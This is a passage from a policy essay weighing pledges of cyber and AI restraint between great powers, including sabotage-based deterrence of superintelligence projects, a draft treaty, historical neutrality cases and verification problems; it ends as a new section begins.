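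A better reply is that the competition argument mostly concerns building AI, which the pledge against domination would not restrict. Even if Southland would seize the chance to dominate, Northland would not have to seize it first, as a hardliner might claim it must. Northland only needs to stay strong enough to stop Southland, so this pledge survives the objection fairly well.

The other promises differ in how much Northland would lose if it kept its word and Southland didn't. Northland would lose little by sparing Southland's hospitals in peacetime, since damaging them would bring hardly any benefit. It would also lose little by leaving nuclear command systems alone, unless it was planning a first strike. But it might lose a war if it gave up attacks on military networks while Southland's hackers disabled its air defences. The loss from keeping a human-control rule would fall somewhere in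 between, depending on how much speed matters.

The promise not to make third states choose a side is easier for a rival to exploit. If Northland sold its chips to Midland without conditions while Southland demanded exclusive deals, Southland could gradually build a larger bloc. Northland would probably want Southland to make the same promise.

### Too useful to give up

Many governments would not want to give up offensive cyber operations even if a rival promised to abstain too, because they use them for several purposes. Sutton told a conference in September that demand for these operations "far exceeds the supply" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She described them as a tool that leaders can use before they resort to physical force. On this view, a total ban could make violence more likely, because a president who wanted to do more than impose sanctions would have fewer choices short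 of bombing.

Cyber operations can also support an ordinary military attack. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) describes plans to prepare tools for disrupting an enemy's communications alongside airstrikes. American officials cite recent operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples. Sutton told Congress that combining different effects in Venezuela helped the United States complete its mission without losing any American lives.

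How much the cyber part contributed is unclear. Trump and others said that a cyberattack had caused power cuts during the Venezuelan operation. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop, the news site that published Otto's report, thought hackers might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the power cuts by themselves. Sutton has said that expanding these capabilities is her single priority, so she has a reason to stress their value. Still, commanders ask for more operations than the Pentagon can supply, which suggests they find them of at least some use.

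Governments are at least as attached to espionage. UN negotiations on cybersecurity routinely exclude it, and Lewis thinks limits on espionage or cyberwar are harder to discuss because the two are so closely linked. When Russia and China resisted direct references to the law of war, some Western powers did not mind, because the impasse left them freer to act.

Preparation for war is harder to separate from war itself. Sutton says China has gone beyond spying and is placing disruptive capabilities inside US critical infrastructure, which it could use in a future conflict to hamper military logistics and delay American deployments. She says two state-sponsored hacking groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, are hard to remove because they persist even after discovery. Ferren, in *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran*, also writes that Chinese operators remain inside American infrastructure.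 If this is right, China is doing what a strict reading of its own "peaceful use" proposal would forbid.

### The American habit of acting first

The United States has its own reasons to enter other countries' networks in peacetime. In 2023 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that embraced "defend forward", which means confronting cyber threats close to their source. Suppose Southland's hackers are preparing to attack Northland's banks. Under "defend forward", Northland would look for the hackers' systems abroad and disrupt them before the attack began, rather than wait and try to block it. Southland would see this as an intrusion, even if Northland called it defence.

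This approach has lasted through changes of government. In a briefing archived by The American Presidency Project, the first Trump administration announced that it had repealed an Obama-era directive and reversed its restraints on offensive cyber operations. "Defend forward" then remained policy under Biden. In the March 2026 strategy, the White House promises to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" and to use its full range of offensive and defensive operations. Sutton told Congress the following month that a purely defensive posture was no longer enough and the United States must "continuously shape the battlespace on our terms".

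The Congressional Research Service, in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), sees signs of a more aggressive posture in the strategy but finds that each of its six policy areas mirrors earlier policies. Defense One reported that a new Pentagon strategy, with a stronger emphasis on offensive operations and AI, was due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since published it.

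The US military's cyber command is also seeking more money for AI. It asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million in 2027, Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. According to the budget documents, the AI should help operators respond faster than humans could alone. The armed forces might therefore resist a rule that slows them down, although this goal doesn't rule out a human decision before an attack.

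The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad* reports that Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August allowing approved private companies to conduct offensive operations against foreign criminal groups under federal direction. According to Lawfare, the March strategy had not expressly authorised this. The memorandum excludes as targets any groups that belong to a foreign government or work "wholly at its direction".

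The word "wholly" could cause trouble because a Southland gang might steal money for itself most of the time and occasionally spy for its government. If a Northland company attacked the gang under such a programme, Southland might treat this as an attack by Northland on Southland's intelligence service. A promise about cyber operations would need to cover the companies a government authorises as well as its own hackers. Otherwise, Northland could keep its promise while a company it had authorised did the forbidden work.

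All this supports Lewis's judgement that no major power will renounce offensive cyber operations. He thinks the threat isn't frightening enough to change that. The United States and the Soviet Union began serious arms negotiations after they nearly fought a nuclear war over Cuba, and no cyberattack has caused a comparable shock.

### What a limited ban would leave alone

The objection is very strong against a promise to use cyberspace only for peaceful purposes, at least if the promise is read strictly, but much weaker against a limited ban that does not cover espionage and permits attacks on military targets in wartime.

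Lewis himself suggests a new rule that states not place malware on other countries' infrastructure in peacetime to disrupt it later. This would close the gap that the UN norms leave for code hidden in a power grid. He thinks the rule would be stabilising even though no country will renounce surprise attacks.

Such a rule could still leave a state with no cyberattack ready when war breaks out, because it couldn't prepare one in peacetime. Governments might therefore accept the rule more readily for hospitals and water supplies than for railways that also carry troops. The rule would also ban planting disruptive code without banning the access needed to plant it. If Northland's spies break into a Southland power company's network and only read its emails, they have kept the rule, but they could use the same access to plant disruptive code later.

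The other narrow promises remain defensible for similar reasons. A ban on attacks against nuclear command systems would rule out few operations that any government could safely use. A human-control rule would not put any target off limits. A promise to keep out of third states' networks would restrict governments more, particularly if it covered espionage, because they would have to stop using some convenient servers and spying on some countries of interest. The pledge against domination would still allow nearly all of these everyday operations.

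### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

The last objection comes from people who are as worried about AI dominance as the supporters of abstention are. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states can prevent such dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this **mutual assured AI malfunction**, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

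The argument starts from Southland's position. If Northland races to build superintelligence, it might succeed and use the result to dominate Southland, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger every country. Either way, Southland has a reason to stop the project. Large AI projects are hard to hide and protect, so Northland should expect Southland to disable the project before it is finished. If Northland understands this, it has little reason to start.

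Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses. Espionage is at the bottom, because a state has to know what its rival is building. The higher steps are, in order, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to develop better cyber options to avoid them.

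*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an all-out race. It criticises a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would not wait for the United States to gain a monopoly on power. But it also rejects a voluntary halt to AI development, arguing that armed forces want the dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and that each side would fear the other was continuing in secret. It concludes that, "without the threat of force", states will break treaties that require a halt.

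A hypothetical example shows why a general cyber ban would conflict with this plan. Suppose a bid for dominance would cost Northland 30 and have a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100. If nobody interferes, Northland expects to gain 30, so it makes the bid. If Southland's sabotage would stop three-quarters of the bids that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 15%. Northland then expects to lose 15, so it does not bid.

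Now suppose Southland has given up cyberattacks and can only threaten missile strikes. Northland may doubt that Southland would risk a war. If Northland sees only a one in four chance that Southland would stop an otherwise successful project, its own chance of success is 45%, so it expects to gain 15 and goes ahead. The cyber ban has removed the threats that Northland found believable, and Southland must now either accept domination or start a war.

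Southland might call its sabotage self-defence and say its use of cyberspace was still peaceful. But if "peaceful" use includes attacking a data centre that has not yet harmed anyone, the ban doesn't forbid much.

### A treaty that permits attacks

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, leads to a similar conflict in a different way. MIRI's governance team published the draft in November 2025, and it would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. Under the main terms in MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would sign first, limit the size of AI training runs and accept an inspection system.

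If members have credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows them to impose sanctions, restrict its assets, deny visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they can carry out targeted cyber or military operations against it.

The article sets conditions for the use of force. Members must first exhaust the alternatives, except in an emergency. They must limit harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stops. An Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. MIRI argues that frightened states may attack such projects with or without a treaty, and that the draft gives them other ways to deal with the threat first.

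These conditions make Article XII narrower than MAIM, under which each state decides for itself when a project has become intolerable. But the review might not work when it matters most, because the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides unanimously. If China attacked an American data centre, the two would have to agree on whether the attack was justified.

The draft is compatible with some forms of cyber abstention. As a first step towards the draft's adoption, MIRI suggests that the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But the White House strategy lists data centres as critical infrastructure, together with hospitals, water utilities and the power grid. If the promise covered all data centres, it would protect facilities that Article XII later allows members to attack. The negotiators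 would need to write an exception for illegal AI projects, and both governments would have to accept in advance that it might apply to them.

### When sabotage goes wrong

Sabotage is a dangerous way to keep the peace, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards. They want rivals to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so nobody mistakes the sabotage of an AI project for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities. Inspections could help distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs everyday AI services. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report whether it was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

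Covert sabotage is also a flawed deterrent. If Northland never discovers why its project failed, it may try again. If it suspects sabotage after an ordinary technical failure, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing. Open attacks are a clearer warning, but they are also more likely to provoke a response.

Southland must carry out any sabotage before Northland's AI becomes powerful enough to defend itself, when the evidence of danger is probably weakest. Mazarr's doubts about acting on this kind of intelligence therefore apply to sabotage as well as to war. His point about the number of AI sites also applies, since disabling one data centre may achieve little if Northland can move the work to another.

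MAIM also depends on leaving AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. American policy is moving the other way. The White House promises in its cyber strategy to secure the country's AI technology, including data centres, and several RAND researchers recommend the same. Better security would weaken Southland's threat, but it would also keep out criminals and thieves, so few governments would willingly do without it.

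These problems are serious, but they don't justify a general cyber ban. If missiles were Southland's only way to interfere, a misunderstanding might be less likely but would be much more destructive. One possible compromise is a shared off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention briefly. If both countries could shut down an AI project through an agreed mechanism, neither would need to break into the other's networks to stop it. Northland would still have to trust Southland not to use the switch merely to gain a commercial advantage.

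The narrower promises fit better with both plans. The table takes the cyber promises to apply in peacetime.

| What Northland and Southland promise | Threats to sabotage AI projects | Article XII of the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile cyber operations | Conflict | Conflict, without an exception |
| No attacks on critical infrastructure | Conflict if AI data centres or their power plants count | Conflict if AI data centres count |
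| No AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command | Compatible | Compatible |
| A human decision before an attack | Compatible | Compatible |
| No use of AI to dominate others | Compatible | Compatible |
| No use or harm of third states' infrastructure | Conflict if the project is in a third state | Conflict if the project is in a third state |

The pledge against domination and the threat of sabotage could support each other. Patell and Guest worry that the penalty for breaking a public pledge would be too small. The threat of losing an expensive AI project would increase that penalty, at least until Northland was strong enough to ignore the threat. The pledge would also give Southland less reason to attack. But even if Southland trusted Northland's intentions completely, it could still sabotage a project for fear of an accident if it thought Northland could not control it.

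Midland does worse under both plans. If Northland trained its most powerful AI in Midland's data centre, Southland's threat would extend to Midland and to the hospitals that share the building. Refusing to sign the draft treaty would not exempt Midland either, because Article XII covers any state or actor that tries to build superintelligence, apparently including those that never joined.

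## Whether great powers have kept such promises

Small countries between strong neighbours, like Midland, have often relied on a promise that armies would leave them alone. Great powers have also promised one another to keep weapons out of certain places or to give up certain practices. Some of these promises lasted for generations, while others failed within months. They differed in who guaranteed them, how easily others could detect a breach, and how much a country could gain by cheating.

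### Belgium and the Netherlands in 1914

Belgium received one of the strongest promises in nineteenth-century diplomacy. In the Treaty of London of 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed its independence and neutrality, and Belgium agreed to stay neutral permanently.

The promise to respect Belgium's neutrality held in 1870, when neighboring France and Prussia went to war. Prussia's leader, Otto von Bismarck, assured Belgium in writing that Prussia would respect its neutrality if France did. Britain also signed a treaty with each of the two, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded it. Both therefore knew that invading Belgium would mean fighting Britain as well.

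In 1914 Britain's intentions were much less clear. According to Hansard (1914), the record of British parliamentary debates, Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey told the House of Commons on 3 August that he had asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said it would, unless another power violated it first. The German foreign minister doubted that he could answer, because any reply might reveal part of the war plan. Later that day Grey told the House that, according to the Belgian legation, Germany had given Belgium twelve hours to let German troops through or be treated as an enemy (Hansard, 1914). Germany invaded Belgium the next morning.

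Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg openly admitted to the German parliament that the invasion of Belgium was "contrary to the dictates of international law", in the translation that The Spectator (1914) printed. He pleaded necessity and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had reached its military goal. German leaders thought they were fighting for survival and gave little weight to a 75-year-old treaty. They hoped to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, and the route through Belgium avoided the fortresses on the French border.

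The guarantee was also vaguer than it looked. Grey quoted William Gladstone, the prime minister in 1870, who had denied that a guarantee binds every party regardless of its circumstances when the time comes to act. On 29 July 1914 the British cabinet decided that the treaty did not oblige Britain to oppose a German invasion by force. David Lloyd George, a member of that cabinet and later prime minister, thought that a clear warning in July might have made Germany's leaders pause. The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* reports this view but considers it not worth pursuing. The comparison with 1870 makes Lloyd George's view at least plausible, although Germany's plan in 1914 depended much more on crossing Belgium.

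The Netherlands had chosen neutrality for itself and had no such guarantee, yet Germany planned its invasion of Belgium to avoid Dutch territory. According to Abbenhuis (2017), in *Foreign Policy (The Netherlands)*, the German commander, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted the Netherlands to stay neutral because he hoped it would be a "windpipe" through which Germany could "breathe" by continuing to import food and other goods. By the time the British blockade had removed most of this benefit, in 1916 and 1917, Germany could not sustain another front.

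In 1914, Britain considered invading the neutral Netherlands through the mouth of the river Schelde. It decided against this because it expected Germany to respond with a counter-invasion, and because it had ostensibly gone to war to protect neutral Belgium and could not be seen to invade another neutral country.

The Dutch stayed out of the fighting but lost much of their independence. By late 1917 the warring powers effectively controlled what Dutch farmers could export. In March 1918 Britain and the United States seized 137 Dutch merchant ships, a third of the fleet. Germany then threatened war unless it could move unlimited military supplies, and even troops, across the Netherlands. Abbenhuis attributes the Dutch escape to an extraordinary compromise, and to neither side being able to take on an invasion so late in the war. In May 1940 Germany judged differently and invaded the Netherlands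 and Belgium together.

Germany's treatment of Belgium and the Netherlands in August 1914 comes close to an experiment on whether such promises matter. Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality it had guaranteed, and spared the Netherlands, whose neutrality it had not guaranteed. It had more to gain from crossing Belgium than from leaving it alone, but more to gain from leaving the Netherlands alone than from invading. Midland might likewise be safer if both sides find its data centre more useful open than destroyed, but both would then have a reason to demand more from it.

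### Switzerland

The great powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, and no state has invaded the country since. King's College London's *Swiss neutrality* notes that the coalition fighting Napoleon had suspended the arrangement until his final defeat, partly so that its own armies could enter Switzerland.

That record is less reassuring than it seems. Adolf Hitler declared in 1937 that he would respect Switzerland's inviolability "come what may". After the fall of France in 1940, his military drew up Operation Tannenbaum, a plan to conquer the country, according to The National Interest's *How Hitler Almost Invaded Switzerland*. Germany never carried out the plan, but the promise probably had little to do with that. Switzerland was mountainous and could mobilise about 430,000 men, a tenth of its population.

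Swiss neutrality was also useful to Germany during the Second World War. According to War History Online's *To This Day, The Myth Still Abounds*, a popular account and not a strong source, the Swiss helped turn almost four-fifths of Germany's gold into francs. Germany used the francs to buy raw materials from Spain and Portugal. Even if that figure is too high, an occupied Switzerland could hardly have provided the same service.

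Swiss neutrality may also have lasted because the Swiss keep adjusting it. After Russia attacked Ukraine, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* notes. In September 2026 the Swiss voted on a constitutional amendment that would have banned sanctions against warring states unless the UN had imposed them, along with most cooperation with military alliances. Every canton and 70.1% of voters rejected it, Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

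This flexibility suits a small country that has to live with changing neighbours, but it would work badly in a great power's pledge. If Northland reserved the right to decide case by case what counts as domination, Southland would learn very little from the promise.

### The League of Armed Neutrality

Neutral states have sometimes tried to protect themselves by acting together. During the American War of Independence, British ships stopped neutral merchants who traded with Britain's enemies. In 1780 Catherine II of Russia declared that neutral ships could trade between the ports of countries at war and carry their goods, except war supplies (contraband). She also declared that a blockade was valid only if warships enforced it. Denmark-Norway and Sweden joined Russia that year in a league to defend these principles with their navies, and several other states followed.

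Britain never accepted the principles, though it took some care to avoid a fight with Russia. It was much less careful with the Dutch, whose trade with France and the American rebels did Britain more harm. Britain declared war on the Dutch in December 1780, when they were about to join the League. The other members did not come to their aid, and Catherine reportedly called the League an "armed nullity".

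Much of the programme of the Russian-led League of Armed Neutrality reappeared in the Paris Declaration of 1856, which Britain signed. In the short run, however, the League protected only trade that Britain could tolerate, not the trade Britain most wanted to stop. A league of countries that host data centres might face the same problem, and it would need a member strong enough to lead it as Russia did.

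### Laos after 1962

The neutralisation of Laos failed almost at once. In July 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union, China, North Vietnam and ten other governments agreed in Geneva that Laos would be neutral and that foreign troops would leave. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had wanted effective enforcement "machinery" to accompany the agreement, according to *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*. The governments relied on a commission of Indian, Polish and Canadian inspectors.

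Time reported that autumn that the last of 666 American military advisers had left just before the deadline. An estimated 10,000 North Vietnamese troops and technicians had been fighting alongside the Pathet Lao, the Laotian communists. The magazine also reported that the Pathet Lao kept inspectors fenced in at the exit point where they were supposed to watch the North Vietnamese leave.

North Vietnam had a strong reason to break the agreement, because the Ho Chi Minh Trail, its supply route to the war in South Vietnam, ran through eastern Laos. The United States also broke it by continuing its covert CIA programmes and recruiting local fighters for a "secret war" that lasted 13 years, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 19*. This US government account says the agreement probably kept American combat forces out of Laos, but American aircraft still dropped about two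 million tons of bombs on the country.

Laos is most relevant to the promise not to use third states' infrastructure. The Ho Chi Minh Trail was valuable to North Vietnam because it crossed a weak country that could not close it. Rented servers in Midland could be valuable to Northland for the same reason, and Northland could deny using them much more easily than North Vietnam could deny using the trail.

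### Antarctica and outer space

Two Cold War agreements have done much better. In 1959 twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes. Their treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. It also lets members inspect one another's stations and sets aside the dispute over who owns the continent. No state is known to have built a military base there since the treaty took effect, but a base in Antarctica would be expensive to supply and far from any likely war.

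The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons there or missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. No government is known to have broken the orbital ban. The superpowers gave up little by accepting it, because missiles on land or in submarines can do the same job at lower cost and are easier to control.

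The Soviet Union came close to doing what the treaty banned. From about 1969 it deployed a system designed to send a nuclear warhead along an orbital path and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. American officials decided this did not breach the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warheads. A government that wants most of what a ban forbids will look for a design that the ban's wording does not cover.

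The ban may now be harder to uphold. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. That April Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Armed forces depend on satellites far more than they did in 1967, so an attacker would gain more from such a weapon.

In the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, governments gave up Antarctic bases and orbital bombs before their armed forces had come to rely on either. But hackers already work for dozens of governments, and a promise about AI-enabled attacks would require those governments to stop something they do every day.

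### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it but greatly expanded its own programme soon after signing. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly did civilian research.

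The Soviet government violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of the treaty's first two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

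President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and no comparable American programme has come to light since. The United States could probably have hidden one too, but it had a large nuclear arsenal, and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons would add much to it.

Nixon's decision was a public vow by one government, much like the one Patell and Guest discuss for AI. The United States seems to have kept it, but it did not reassure the Soviet Union. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were continuing in secret, and used that to justify doing the same.

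### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

The closest precedent for a promise about cyber operations dates from 25 September 2015. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. Nobody guaranteed the promise, and it did not cover ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers could steal an American aircraft design for their air force without breaking the promise, but they could not pass it to a Chinese airliner company.

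The temptation to cheat was strong. In June 2015, FireEye, an American security company, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) that the Chinese government used commercial espionage to sustain economic growth. The hackers faced very little risk and relatively few costs.

The best-known measurement of what followed is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, counting only cases where a group had entered a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 were in American organisations' networks and 80 were in 25 other countries.

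Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90% decline in two years. The monthly count fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*.

FireEye's figures come from its own investigations and its customers' systems, so they leave out intrusions that went unnoticed there. The graph also shows "active" compromises, and FireEye probably counted a long intrusion in every month it lasted, since one month had more than 60 and the total for over three years was only 262. If so, part of the fall could have come from victims removing intruders sooner.

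A bigger problem is that the promise cannot explain most of the decline, which happened before Obama and Xi made their agreement. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. There was a further drop shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye thinks China may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

The company offers several other explanations. Xi was centralising the armed forces' cyber units, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state hackers for private business. In 2013 a report by Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye later bought, had publicly blamed a Chinese military unit for years of corporate theft. The United States charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in September 2015 it was threatening sanctions. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's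 chief executive, stressed both the charges and the embarrassment caused by the 2013 report. Mandia had founded Mandiant, so his explanation also promoted his own firm's work.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated" and still successful. These causes cannot be separated using the data. The most natural reading is that China was already cutting back, for its own reasons and under American pressure, and the promise let both presidents announce the result.

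Some groups never stopped, and 13 of them broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It is often unclear whether these intrusions broke the promise because, as the analysts point out, a theft is hard to classify without knowing what the thief did with the data. One group collected files from an American technology company on navigational software, which can guide a missile or a commercial product. Others entered semiconductor firms, but the analysts saw no data leave. Even so, the security executives and government advisers whom Reuters interviewed in June 2016 thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

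In March 2018, however, the US Trade Representative found that China was still supporting intrusions into American companies' networks, and in November it added that the attacks had become more frequent and more sophisticated. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking more than 45 technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations.

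The Trade Representative's findings deserve some caution because the Trump administration used them to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. The criminal charges are harder to dismiss, since they named the accused and described the methods in detail. They also covered hacking from about 2006 to 2018, so some theft may have continued through the supposed pause. At best, the promise seems to have limited commercial theft for two or three years, while the threat of sanctions was recent and relations were fairly good.

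### Comparing the cases

| Promise | Who stood behind it | Could others see a breach? | What a cheat stood to gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss neutrality, 1815 | The great powers | Yes, at once | Little, against strong resistance | No invasion since |
| Belgian neutrality, 1839 | Five great powers | Yes, at once | A fast route into France | Held for 75 years, then Germany invaded |
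| Dutch neutrality, 1914–18 | Nobody | Yes, at once | Less than from leaving the country open | No invasion, but heavy pressure on trade |
| Free neutral shipping, 1780 | The League's navies | Yes, when a ship was seized | Cutting off an enemy's supplies | Britain never agreed and was only partly restrained |
| Neutral Laos, 1962 | Fourteen governments | Partly | A supply route, or a way to attack it | Both sides cheated almost at once |
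| Peaceful Antarctica, 1959 | The treaty's members | Yes, with inspections | Very little | No known military base since |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | The treaty's members | Launches yes, payloads less so | Little that missiles could not do | No known breach |
| No biological weapons, 1972 | The treaty's members | Hardly | A weapon that rivals had given up | The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades |
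| No commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Nobody | Sometimes, and usually late | Valuable trade secrets | Intrusions fell, then American officials found renewed theft |

Promises tended to last longer where a breach would be visible and would bring little gain. Switzerland, Antarctica and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit fit this pattern, as do the failures in Laos and over biological weapons. But the two conditions often occur together, so these cases can't show which matters more.

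Two exceptions suggest that the size of the expected gain matters more than whether a breach would be visible. Germany openly violated Belgium's neutrality because it expected to gain so much. The United States apparently did without a secret biological programme, though one would have been hard to detect, because it saw little to gain. Two cases are weak evidence, however, and a visible breach at least gives other countries a chance to react.

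Nine cases are a small sample, and a different nine might look better or worse. Governments also choose which promises to make, and they most readily give up things they don't want. The Antarctic Treaty may therefore have lasted more because governments gave up little they wanted than because they acted in good faith. Some promises that appear to have been kept may also have been broken in secret.

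Such comparisons can warn us which conditions to watch. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that a precedent can be instructive even when the technologies differ greatly. One lesson concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. In their view, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

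In 1914 Germany was far stronger than Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and its choices followed its interests rather than its earlier promises. This is discouraging for a pledge not to use AI to dominate others, which would be tested when Northland was similarly stronger than Southland. Germany also had other great powers to worry about, while a Northland with a true decisive advantage would have none.

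A peacetime ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems looks somewhat like the orbital ban, because a government that isn't planning a nuclear war gains little by breaking it. A general ban on hostile cyber operations combines the main weaknesses of the 2015 promise and the biological weapons ban, because cheating would be both valuable and easy to hide.

### What Germany paid for Belgium

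A state can still suffer for breaking a promise to respect neutrality. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914, the day German troops entered Belgium. If the treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality helped bring about that declaration, Germany's breach of it contributed to a war with the British Empire.

How much the treaty contributed to Britain's entry into the war is disputed. Grey appealed to interest as well as honour, telling the Commons that if Belgium lost its independence, the Netherlands would be next, and that Britain could not let a single power dominate western Europe. Few historians now think Belgium was the real reason Britain entered. On that view, Britain might have fought even if Germany had respected the treaty, and the breach did Germany less harm than it seems.

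But the treaty probably made the decision easier. It gave ministers who disliked the war a reason to stay in the cabinet and gave the public a simpler cause than the balance of power. It also helped keep Britain from invading the Netherlands.

Other broken promises had similar but smaller effects. The Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons, so it could not openly threaten anyone with them. After 2015, American prosecutors could accuse China of breaking its promise as well as American law. A promise that fails to stop a country from cheating may still limit what that country can do openly and give others a reason to act together.

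A penalty for breaking a promise deters a state only if the state expects it beforehand and thinks it too high. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was apparently astonished that Britain would go to war over the treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality, which he called a "scrap of paper". By the time he learned that it would, the German army was already in Belgium, and it stayed there until 1918.

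## Whether compliance could be verified

Other states could see without inspectors that the German army had entered Belgium. A state could break most of the promises about AI much less visibly. To check compliance, other states would have to answer three separate questions. Is Northland using its known AI systems for a banned purpose? Does it have secret ones? If an intruder disrupts a Southland network, did Northland's government send the intruder, and did the intrusion involve AI?

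Researchers have made the most progress on checking what large data centres do, and are fairly hopeful about it. But neutrality promises mostly limit how a state uses AI rather than how much it builds, and a cyberattack takes far less computing power than training an advanced model.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Missile silos are large, fixed and visible in satellite photographs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that every nuclear arms control agreement before 1987 relied on each side monitoring the other by its own means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of that year added inspectors, but US Secretary of State George Shultz still testified that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification".

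An AI model is a collection of files that someone can copy and hide on a few hard drives. If a country deleted a banned model in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not know whether another copy existed. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data.

It is also easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. Northland can show that it has a dangerous AI system by demonstrating the system. To show that it has none, it would have to account for every place where one might be. It could open one laboratory to visitors and explain everyone's work there, but this would not rule out a second laboratory elsewhere.

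A data centre's purpose is harder to observe than its equipment. Satellite images can show roughly how big the data centre is, and other sources may reveal roughly what hardware it contains. But the same chips can be used to design a drug, answer customers' questions or plan an attack on a power grid, and the building looks the same from above in each case.

Closer inspection would help, but it could expose secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn things about his security services that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. Northland's generals might likewise object to disclosing the locations of all their AI chips, since Southland could use the information to choose targets. Concern about trade secrets is also one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system.

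Harack and colleagues think AI is much easier to verify than cyber weapons, for which they say verification may be "nearly impossible". Someone could create a cyber weapon in any country on ordinary hardware worth a few hundred dollars. When they wrote, even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train. This difference is less helpful for verifying a ban on AI-enabled cyberattacks, because a country can train a model openly for legitimate reasons, then use it for an attack that needs only a little more hardware.

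### The same model defends and attacks

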